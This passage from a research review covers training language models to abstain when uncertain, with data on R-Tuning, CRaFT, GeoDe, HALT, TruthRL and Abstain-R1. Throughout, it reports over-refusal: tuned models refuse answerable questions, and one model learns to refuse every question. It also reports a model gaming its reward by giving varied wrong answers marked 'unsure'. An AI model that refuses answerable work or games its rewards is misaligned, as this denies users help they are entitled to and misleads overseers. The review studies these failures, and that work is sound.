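The models in these early studies are from 2023 or before, and far weaker than current ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used newer, though still small, models to find out which examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set affect abstention. The researchers worked with 64,000 instructions and responses and four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated the effect of each example with an influence function,

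$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, 𝓛(*z*, θ) is the loss on training example *z*, and *f* measures how probable the model makes abstention on 300 unanswerable questions. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change. The score predicts how *f* would respond if training gave the example very slightly more weight. A positive score means that the example should encourage abstention, and a negative one that it should discourage it.

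Many of the highest- and lowest-scoring examples involved unanswerable questions. In one example with a positive score, the question was what Alice from Wonderland's social security number is, and the response was a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. In one with a negative score, the question was whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the response was a confident comparison.

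The researchers then selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from one end of the ranking and retrained each model after changing them in one of several ways. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Replacing the responses with abstentions worked far better. The table shows recall (the share of unanswerable test questions on which the model abstained), followed by precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate).

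| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% / 66% | 39% / 66% | 43% / 63% | 49% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% / 75% | 48% / 67% | 56% / 69% | 63% / 64% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% / 73% | 47% / 72% | 63% / 66% | 49% / 72% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 60% / 71% | 63% / 68% |

Adding refusals to well-chosen examples raised recall by 14 to 21 points, compared with at most 5 points when the same number were added to random examples. In three of the four models, rewriting examples predicted to discourage abstention worked best. Many of the other examples probably had cautious responses already, which left less to change. This supports a basic idea of refusal tuning, that a model learns most from refusals that replace answers it should not have given.

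The improvement came with more over-refusal. In OLMo2-7B, precision fell by 9 points as recall rose by 16, and accuracy stayed at about 70%, which is consistent with the additional mistaken refusals roughly cancelling out the additional correct ones. The researchers call the loss of precision minor and note that a combined measure of precision and recall improved.

The effect was also narrow. The 300 questions used to compute the influence scores mostly had unknown answers or false premises, and abstention increased most on test questions of those two kinds. It increased much less on subjective questions and on questions that left out necessary context. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples often increased abstention less than rewriting random ones. These differences arise partly because the researchers selected examples for their effect on the first two kinds.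 Even so, a single meta-skill should have improved all four, and the results look more like several overlapping abilities.

An influence ranking computed on OLMo2-1B usually also worked better than random selection for the other three models, so the useful examples were not specific to one model. The ranking can transfer because an unanswerable question is unanswerable for every model, whereas gaps in knowledge differ between models. When Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with labels made for Mistral or Baichuan models, it refused 61% or 81%, respectively, of the questions it could answer, compared with 43% with its own labels. However, the borrowed labels also contained more refusals, which would have made the model more cautious anyway.

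### What the averages can hide

None of these tests sorts wrong answers by how strongly they depend on the subject, so a good average could hide a failure on associated hallucinations. LLaMA-3-8B would refuse 73% of all its errors but only 28% of the associated ones, at the rates from the split experiment by Cheang and colleagues. The 73% is close to the 72% of unknown Natural Questions that the fine-tuned model of Cheng and colleagues refused, which looked like successful transfer.

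The similarity doesn't show that the same thing happened on Natural Questions, where the "unknown" label included questions the model answered correctly up to nine times out of ten and the mix of errors was probably different. Yang and colleagues assume that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. If so, most errors in the trivia datasets are closer to the unassociated kind, on which refusal tuning works best.

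The fall in refusals from 84% on TriviaQA to 72% on Natural Questions may also partly reflect a different mix of errors rather than unfamiliar phrasing. Natural Questions is drawn from real searches, so its questions may concern well-known subjects more often and produce more associated hallucinations. Researchers could check this by reporting refusal rates separately for famous and obscure subjects, or by blocking attention to the subject of each question, as Cheang and colleagues did.

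## How many correct answers are lost, and why

Nearly all the earlier experiments that succeeded also caused over-refusal. After Cheang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B, it refused 29.5% of the sentences it had previously completed correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) investigates the causes of over-refusal and presents a remedy, CRaFT.

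They tuned two chat models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on two kinds of question. For exam questions, they trained on 5,000 examples from MMLU and tested on other MMLU questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For trivia, they trained on 10,000 examples from TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

### What fine-tuning costs without any refusals

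The table shows LLaMA3-8B's correct and wrong answers as shares of all trivia questions; the model refused the rest. "Refusal tuning" here means the basic recipe, which sorts training questions only by whether the model answers them correctly.

| | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
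| Original model, prompted to admit ignorance | 53.9% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Plain tuning | 55.0% | 38.1% | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| Refusal tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% | 25.6% |

Refusal tuning lowered the model's rate of correct answers by 21.4 points on TriviaQA and 23.1 on Natural Questions. Plain tuning, in which every training question kept its answer, lowered it by 11.8 and 19.3 points. By this comparison, the refusal labels account for 9.6 points of the loss on TriviaQA and 3.8 on Natural Questions.

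The plain-tuned model is an imperfect control, because the researchers trained it with an ordinary prompt and tested it with one that invited it to say "I don't know". It declined to answer 30% of Natural Questions. The original model declined just as often with the same prompt, yet it answered 10 percentage points more of them correctly. On TriviaQA, plain tuning raised the error rate by 5 points even though the model also declined 7% of the questions. More refusals can't explain the extra errors, so plain tuning must have made some answers worse.

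The loss on trivia has several possible causes. Plain tuning taught the model answers to randomly chosen questions, including facts it didn't know, and earlier studies linked training on unknown facts to hallucination. The researchers also retrained all of the model's weights for trivia, but trained only a small number of added weights for exam questions, where plain tuning raised LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU from 66.8% to 69.5%. Part of the loss on trivia may not be real, because a reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. If the model gave shorter replies after tuning, it had fewer chances to include one.

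Some ability to single out errors did carry over to Natural Questions, but the general damage from fine-tuning cancelled the benefit. Compared with the original model, the refusal-tuned model gave 57% fewer correct answers and 57% fewer wrong ones, as expected from refusing 57% of the questions at random. Compared with the plain-tuned control, it gave 47% fewer wrong answers and only 18% fewer correct ones, while on TriviaQA the reductions were 65% and 17%.

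Far fewer correct answers were lost in transfer between exams. On ARC-Challenge, refusal tuning lowered LLaMA3-8B's correct answers from 80.6% to 79.4% and its errors from 19.5% to 16.2%. On MMLU itself, correct answers fell from 66.8% to 63.9% and errors from 33.1% to 21.6%. Plain tuning would have raised correct answers on MMLU, so the refusal labels lowered them by about 5.6 points relative to plain tuning.

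### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One, which they call a static conflict, arises when two questions have almost the same hidden state but the model happened to answer one correctly and the other wrongly. The questions get opposite labels, but a model that can't distinguish them will respond to both in the same way.

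They measure how common this is by looking, for each question in the refusal set D0, for its closest match in the answered set D1:

$$\mathrm{CRSS}=\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x_i\in D_0}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{x_j\in D_1}\cos(h_i,h_j)>0.97\Big]$$

Here *h* is the hidden state of a question at the last layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the closest match has a cosine similarity above 0.97. If 1,000 of 4,000 refusal questions have such a match, the conflict rate is 25%. Zhu and colleagues found many of these pairs in both models' training data.

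Two questions can have highly similar hidden states without the model confusing them. Exam questions share a format, which makes their hidden states alike, but a small remaining difference could be enough to separate them. The conflict rate also rises with the number of answered questions, because each refusal question has more possible matches. A selection method that keeps fewer answered questions can therefore lower the rate without resolving any real conflict.

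When similar questions have conflicting labels, the mix of labels determines whether the model answers or refuses. Zhu and colleagues trained on four refusals for every answered question, although LLaMA3-8B originally got only a third of TriviaQA wrong. If the model can't distinguish five training questions, four of which are labelled "I don't know", it minimises its loss by giving refusal a probability of 80%. The researchers always took the most probable next word in testing, so the model would refuse all similar questions, including the ones it could answer. With two answered questions for every refusal, it would tend to answer them all, as long as it could recall the answers.

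An experiment in *Purging the Gray Zone* confirms that this ratio matters. The researchers fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share rose, the tuned model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and weaker on datasets where the model knew less. Some of the over-refusal in these studies therefore results from how researchers composed the training set.

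### Why correctness jumps and certainty doesn't

To reduce static conflicts, Zhu and colleagues select questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. They argue that a small change in a hidden state can switch an answer from right to wrong, whereas certainty changes gradually.

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49%. If a slightly different hidden state reverses these figures, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so the question moves from the answered set to the refusal set. But the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the two probabilities, is 0.693 in both cases.

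This example also shows a weakness in the argument. The probability of the right answer changed smoothly too, from 51% to 49%, and only the label jumped. Any label based on a threshold jumps in this way, whether the threshold applies to correctness or to certainty. In the exam experiments, Zhu and colleagues measure correctness as the probability of the right letter, which varies as smoothly as the entropy. A developer can still use certainty to find questions near the threshold and leave them out.

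### Questions the model learns to answer during tuning

The other cause, which Zhu and colleagues call a dynamic conflict, is that the labels are based on what the model could answer before tuning. During tuning, the model may become able to answer a question it originally got wrong, but the target response in the training example is still "I don't know". The model then learns to refuse a question that now resembles the ones it can answer.

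To see how often this happens, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA3-8B on questions it already answered with near-perfect accuracy, then retested it on the whole training set. On MMLU, the original model gave the correct letter a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model gave the correct letter a higher probability on 69% of those questions.

That figure probably overstates the problem. It includes any rise, even from 10% to 11%, and a probability nearly always changes, so about half would rise if the changes were random. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of right answers among ten samples, correctness rose on only 12% of the 42,457 questions where it started below one half. Yet tuning on TriviaQA lost far more correct answers than tuning on MMLU did. Dynamic conflicts may contribute to the loss, but these counts are not evidence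 that they are its main cause on trivia questions.

### A single score for both effects

Zhu and colleagues wanted one number that reflects both lost answers and avoided errors. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score treats a model as a point on a graph, with its share of correct answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other. If the original model is at (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *w*<sub>0</sub>) and the tuned one at (*c*, *w*), the score is the area between the two lines from the origin to these points, divided by the largest area possible:

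$$\mathrm{THS}=\frac{c\,w_0-w\,c_0}{w_0}=c-w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

A perfect model, at (1, 0), has the largest area, and its numerator is *w*<sub>0</sub>. To get the score, we therefore multiply the new share of wrong answers by the original ratio of correct to wrong answers, then subtract the result from the new share of correct answers. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, that ratio is 66.8 to 33.2, or 2.012. Refusal tuning scores 45.4 − (13.2 × 2.012) = 18.8, which matches the published figure.

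The original model always scores zero, as does a model that refuses everything. A model that refuses at random also scores zero, because it loses correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. In the invented example of 100 questions, the original model gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The tuned model gets 38 right and 10 wrong, and scores 23. The model that answers only ten questions, all correctly, scores 10.

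The Truthful Helpfulness Score also credits answers that a model newly gets right. Zhu and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that each give 30 correct answers out of 100, but one makes 20 errors and the other makes 15. The Truthful Helpfulness Score ranks the model with 15 errors higher. Averaging the prudence measure with the reversed over-conservativeness measure ranks that model slightly lower, because it refused more of the questions originally answered correctly, even though it made up for them with new correct answers.

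The penalty for a wrong answer depends on how good the original model was, not on how much harm the error does. For LLaMA3-8B, one wrong answer cancels 4.1 correct ones on ARC-Challenge, 2.0 on MMLU and only 0.7 on Natural Questions. The same score therefore means different things on different datasets.

### How CRaFT selects its training questions

CRaFT leaves the fine-tuning procedure alone and changes only which questions enter it:

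1. Measure the original model's correctness and certainty on every question. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy on questions the model already knows well, and measure its correctness again.
3. Put questions above a correctness threshold in the answered set. Put those below it in the refusal set, but discard any on which the copy improved.
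4. Keep the answered questions with the highest certainty and the refusal questions with the lowest.
5. Tune the original model on what remains.

The results for LLaMA3-8B show correct and wrong answers, followed by the Truthful Helpfulness Score:

| Test set | Refusal tuning by correctness | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.9% / 21.6% / 20.4 | 53.3% / 9.6% / 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (unfamiliar) | 79.4% / 16.2% / 12.2 | 74.1% / 12.7% / 21.4 |
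| TriviaQA | 45.4% / 13.2% / 18.8 | 43.5% / 10.9% / 21.5 |
| Natural Questions (unfamiliar) | 17.2% / 25.6% / −0.1 | 19.0% / 27.5% / 0.4 |

CRaFT has the higher score in every row, but it gives fewer correct answers in three of the four. LLaMA2-7B gives fewer on all four datasets. This is strange for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. On MMLU, the share of questions that LLaMA3-8B refuses rises from 14.5% to 37.1%. Correct answers fall by 10.6 points, but the score still rises because errors fall by 12 points and the formula counts each error double.

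If the score is correct answers minus wrong ones, CRaFT's advantage over ordinary refusal tuning nearly disappears on MMLU. CRaFT scores 43.7 points and ordinary refusal tuning 42.3, compared with 33.7 for the original model. On TriviaQA, both methods score slightly lower than the original model, with 32.6 for CRaFT, 32.2 for ordinary refusal tuning and 33.6 for the original.

The selection rule may explain the extra refusals. Of the two questions in the 51% and 49% example, CRaFT tends to discard the one the model got right, because the model's certainty is low, and to keep the other with its refusal label. This reduces contradictions in the training data, but the tuned model then learns to refuse whenever it is unsure, even when its best guess would have been correct.

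The same rule first discards the errors the model is most confident in, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace. This probably saves some correct answers, because associated hallucinations resemble correct answers inside the model, and training it to refuse the former could make it refuse the latter too. But it also means CRaFT hardly trains the model on the errors that earlier experiments found hardest to refuse.

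Zhu and colleagues tested the two filters separately. On both trivia datasets and with both models, selecting by certainty alone kept 4 to 5 points more correct answers than ordinary refusal tuning, but it also produced 2 to 16 points more errors. Adding the filter for dynamic conflicts reduced errors again but lost most or all of the recovered answers. On exam questions, selecting by certainty alone reduced both correct answers and errors.

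The researchers acknowledge that the improvement on Natural Questions is small. On that dataset, the original LLaMA3-8B scored 5.0 when told to say "I don't know" if unsure, while CRaFT scored 0.4. With LLaMA2-7B, CRaFT scored 6.5 and the prompted original model scored 4.8.

### Training only on clear cases

GeoDe, the method proposed in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also leaves out doubtful questions but uses hidden states to find them. The researchers train a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They then compute each remaining question's distance from the probe's boundary,

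$$d(h)=\frac{|w\cdot h+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

and fine-tune on the 25% that are farthest away. Questions on the "known" side keep the correct answer, and those on the other side get "I don't know". Close to the boundary is the "gray zone" of the title, where known and unknown questions overlap. In the tenth of questions nearest to it, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6.

The main measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 100. It combines a score for how well the model answers the questions it originally got right with a score for how well it refuses those it got wrong. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that its designers chose to be hard for GPT-4.

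| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama3-8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

For Llama3-8B, most of the gain on unfamiliar datasets came from answering known questions. On Natural Questions, its score for those rose from 47 to 54, while its score for refusing unknown questions stayed at about 78. This is better evidence of reduced over-refusal than CRaFT's results, because the model's refusal of unknown questions did not get worse. However, prompting the untuned model to admit ignorance gave a score of 61 on known questions. With Qwen3-8B, the gains on SciQ and SimpleQA were below one point.

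The doubtful questions also seem to do less harm than the name suggests. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on the quarter of questions nearest to the boundary, its reliability on TriviaQA was 73.2, 4.4 points below GeoDe's. A simpler filter, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong, reached 76.2, achieving nearly half of GeoDe's improvement over R-Tuning without access to hidden states.

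GeoDe can do little about an error that the probe mistakes for knowledge. If the hidden state of the question about Obama's birthplace is far on the "known" side, the training example will contain the correct answer, even though the model would have said Chicago. The GeoDe paper lists over-refusal among the method's limitations and describes the trade-off as an open problem.

### Partial answers and adjustable caution

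All these methods either answer a question in full or refuse it, so when a long answer would be only partly wrong, refusing also loses the correct parts. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to leave out just the parts they are likely to get wrong.

HALT first has the pre-trained model write an answer, then splits it into small fragments, such as single facts or steps of a calculation. Another model, Llama3-405B, checks each fragment against a reference answer. In a biography, the facts are mostly independent, so HALT deletes the wrong ones and keeps the rest. In mathematics, medicine and programming, each step may depend on earlier ones, so HALT cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here". It then trains the pre-trained model on these shortened answers.

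Developers can choose how cautious the trained model will be. The researchers sample five answers to each question and rank them by accuracy. Building the training example from one of the less accurate answers gives a more conservative estimate of what the model can do, which makes the trained model more cautious. Each level of caution requires a separate round of training.

At the most cautious setting, a Llama3-70B model trained on all four subjects got 87% of its fragments right on average, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers contained on average 25% of the correct material needed for a full answer, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. These averages imply that for every 100 fragments in a full answer, correct ones fell from about 47 to 25 and wrong ones from about 45 to 4. On this rough estimate, the cautious setting is better than ordinary fine-tuning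 if a wrong fragment does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

If errors tend to come late in an answer, shortening answers could be enough to make them look more accurate. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore compared HALT with a method that cuts a random amount from the end of each training answer, keeping the average length the same as HALT's. HALT generally achieved a better balance of correctness and completeness. They tested each model only on the kinds of task it was trained on, so the results don't show whether partial refusal carries over to new subjects.

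GPT-5 preferred a moderately cautious HALT model's biographies to those of the original Llama3-70B 66% of the time, but preferred HALT's answers in the other three subjects only 42% to 45% of the time. The researchers also trained a variant that marks doubtful fragments as "Uncertain" and leaves them in place. Its answers are about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning, and users decide what to do with the marked parts, much as they do with R-Tuning's padding.

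Another approach avoids retraining for each level of caution. *Purging the Gray Zone* cites two methods from 2024 and 2025 that add a special refusal token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to move probability to it when uncertain. A developer could then have the system refuse whenever

$$P(\text{refusal token}\mid q)>\tau$$

and choose the threshold τ after training. But no threshold can separate a confident error from a correct answer if both give the token the same probability.

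### Refusal tuning with retrieved documents

Many systems give the model search results to read before it answers. Over-refusal in these systems may have a different cause, because the model can fail to use an answer that the search results contain.

GeoDe tuned models on TriviaQA without documents and tested them on questions whose documents contained the answer. The untuned model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% wrongly. The best GeoDe variant answered 55.8% correctly and 9.2% wrongly, so it lost 15 points of correct answers to avoid 20 points of errors. A version that took its labels from the probe but kept every question answered 67.3% correctly and 13.0% wrongly, so it lost only 4 points of correct answers to avoid 16 points of errors. Yet its reliability score was lower, at 61.0 against 69.3, partly because that score ignores questions the tuned model newly gets right. Its Truthful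 Helpfulness Score would be higher, at about 35 against 33.

In October 2026, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro published an independent test, *DeclineCraft*. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models five passages from an older copy of its wiki. The copy covered 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features added later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. On these, a model passed only if it said it didn't know. Claiming that copper horse armour doesn't exist counted as a failure.

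The benchmark included three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Two were trained with Trust-Align, a 2025 method that uses preference optimisation to make models answer only from the supplied documents. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
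|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untuned | about 98% | 49.1% | 35.7% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 22.7% | 89.3% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 44.9% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | about 96% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 24.5% | 89.7% |

The attempt rates for the untuned models can be calculated from their published accuracies. Both Trust-Align models abstained on most of the questions they should have answered and lost more than half of their correct answers.

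Thakur and colleagues point out that Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain if the documents don't contain the answer, whereas the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. But the search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing documents can explain only a small part of the refusals.

The tuned models' refusals of answerable questions were also about as poorly chosen as random ones. If the untuned 3B model refused at random until it attempted only 43.6% of these questions, its accuracy would be about 22%, almost the same as Trust-Align's. For the 7B model, random refusal would give about 26%, slightly better than the tuned model's 24.5%. The tuning did help with unanswerable questions, where random refusal would have raised abstention to only 71% and 81%. So the models learned something about whether a question could be answered from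 the documents, but very little about which of their answers would be wrong. Wagner found a similar separation between answerability and correctness inside untuned models.

Thakur and colleagues compared the tuned models with 40 other configurations, each a model with reasoning on or off. For each attempt rate, they recorded the highest abstention rate among the configurations that attempted at least that share of questions. The tuned models were at or near these maximums, and the researchers conclude that tuning moved them along the trade-off rather than beyond it. That is a demanding standard for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the maximums come from much larger systems, and the untuned 3B model started well below them. But none of the 40 configurations attempted fewer than 78.7% of the answerable questions, and one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate while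 attempting more questions.

Part of Abstain-R1's result comes from its prompt. With the same prompt, the untuned 3B model already abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts on answerable questions by about 3, a much better trade-off than it appears from the comparison with the ordinary prompt.

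## Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Supervised refusal tuning fixes its labels before training starts, so they can become outdated as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's current response to each training question, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the model becomes able to answer a question halfway through training, its correct answers earn reward from then on.

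### How the scoring works

The recent studies all use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. The model gives several responses to the same question, and the method compares each one's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for response *i*, *G* is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

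Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model responds eight times, with five wrong answers, two right ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is −0.375, so abstaining is better than average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.375 and abstaining becomes less likely. Under this formula, a group of responses discourages abstention only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues say that any group containing a correct answer does so.

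They also tried a binary reward, which gave −1 to everything except a correct answer. Abstaining therefore earned the same as a wrong answer, and the model soon hardly ever abstained.

### When it pays to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do. It proposes that developers change how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

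A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is at least 0 and less than 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With no penalty, *t* is 0 and the expected score is *p*, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

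Some studies reward abstention directly. If abstaining earns *a* and a wrong answer costs *c*, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

The threshold for TruthRL's reward is therefore 50%. These formulas give the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right, but they don't provide a way to make that estimate.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

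| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the trend is clear. At −0.5, even a blind guess among four options has the same expected reward as abstaining, and neither model abstained.

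With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite refused every question. Before training it got 47% right and 53% wrong, so answering every question would earn slightly less than zero on average, while refusing every question earns 0.3. A selective model would earn more, but refusing everything is probably easier to learn. Qwen was more selective. It abstained on about 34 more questions per hundred than the untrained model given the same fifth option. About half of the answers to those extra questions would have been right, compared with 71% of all the answers the untrained model gave.

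### Transfer to new datasets

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which appeared in earlier sections, and on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. The table shows correct and wrong answers when the models had no documents to read and had to rely on knowledge stored in their weights.

| Model and method | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
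|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, prompt only | 40% / 45% | 44% / 49% | 34% / 54% | 11% / 65% |
| Llama3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 26% / 40% | 26% / 43% | 23% / 27% | 5% / 25% |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthRL | 39% / 16% | 44% / 31% | 33% / 19% | 8% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 31% / 48% | 28% / 60% | 25% / 61% | 8% / 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 15% / 22% | 12% / 13% | 12% / 8% | 1% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 25% / 9% | 24% / 25% | 23% / 13% | 4% / 5% |

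On Natural Questions, TruthRL cut Llama's error rate by 18 points with almost no loss of correct answers, a much better result than supervised refusal tuning achieved there in earlier studies. Part of its advantage over R-Tuning in this table may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. They labelled a training question for refusal only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question the model got right even once counted as known.

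The transfer was also incomplete. A model that judged its chances accurately would answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong, so more than half of its answers on any large dataset should be right. On MuSiQue, only 34% of Llama's answers and 40% of Qwen's were right. Wei and colleagues score models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, so both models would have scored higher on MuSiQue by abstaining on every question.

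TruthRL differed most from supervised tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that has little in common with the training questions. The untuned model solved 83% of the problems. After R-Tuning it refused 91% and solved 2%, while after TruthRL it refused 3% and solved 85%. The refusal labels may not be the only cause of the drop after R-Tuning, because the model solved only 16% after supervised training on the correct answers alone. When the researchers trained the model on its own written reasoning, it still solved 80%.

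Two further comparisons, both with Llama given documents to read, tested whether the scores need to reflect the model's current answers. In the first, Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to the TruthRL reward, so that abstaining earned +1 on questions the original model had never got right. The average score over the four datasets fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model changed. In the second, direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of responses scored −10.1. Refreshing the responses each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. These results favour using current answers, although the fixed labels also changed the size of the rewards, and preference optimisation is a different algorithm.

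An and Xu provide a cleaner comparison. They trained Llama3-8B on ParaRel once by supervised tuning and once by GRPO, both times with labels based on whether repeated answers agree. They then replaced those labels with their own fine-grained reward. The model gives ten answers and marks each "sure" or "unsure", and a separate program groups answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earns a point if at least five answers agree, and "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. A correct answer earns a separate reward. The table uses the same reliability measure as the GeoDe results in the previous section.

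| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, agreement labels | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO, agreement labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, fine-grained reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

Supervised tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the training dataset and much worse on the other three. With Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning with agreement labels also beat supervised tuning on all three unfamiliar datasets. The separate reward for correct answers was essential. Without it, the model learned to earn the confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and marking them "unsure", so it refused almost every question.

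### Rewards for recognising unanswerable questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a different ability, recognising that a question is unanswerable and explaining why. They first gave Qwen2.5-3B supervised training on worked examples, then used GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable because, for example, a needed value was missing. On the unanswerable problems, saying "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was wrong with the question earned another 0.7. On the answerable ones, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

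This reward penalises abstaining on an answerable question even when the model can't answer it. Suppose a question has a 40% chance of being unanswerable, and the model has no chance of finding the answer if there is one. Guessing earns 0, while abstaining earns an average of at most 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, even with a perfect explanation. So Abstain-R1's results are evidence about recognising unanswerable questions, not gaps in parametric knowledge.

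On the researchers' main test, which resembles the supervised examples, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, and mistaken refusals barely changed, from 19% to 20%. Supervised training alone raised correct refusals to 52%, and putting five examples in the prompt raised them to 59% without training.

The gains were smaller on two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues had not used in training. On Abstain-QA, correct refusals rose from 30% to 40%, while mistaken refusals rose from 15% to 17% and accuracy hardly changed. On the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, refusals rose from 82% to 91%. The SelfAware test left out the answerable questions, so it could not measure mistaken refusals.

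The penalty for refusing answerable questions did the most to prevent over-refusal. Without it, the model refused 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones. When trained without any unanswerable questions, the model reached 68% accuracy on answerable questions but refused only 4% of unanswerable ones.

### When training removes abstention

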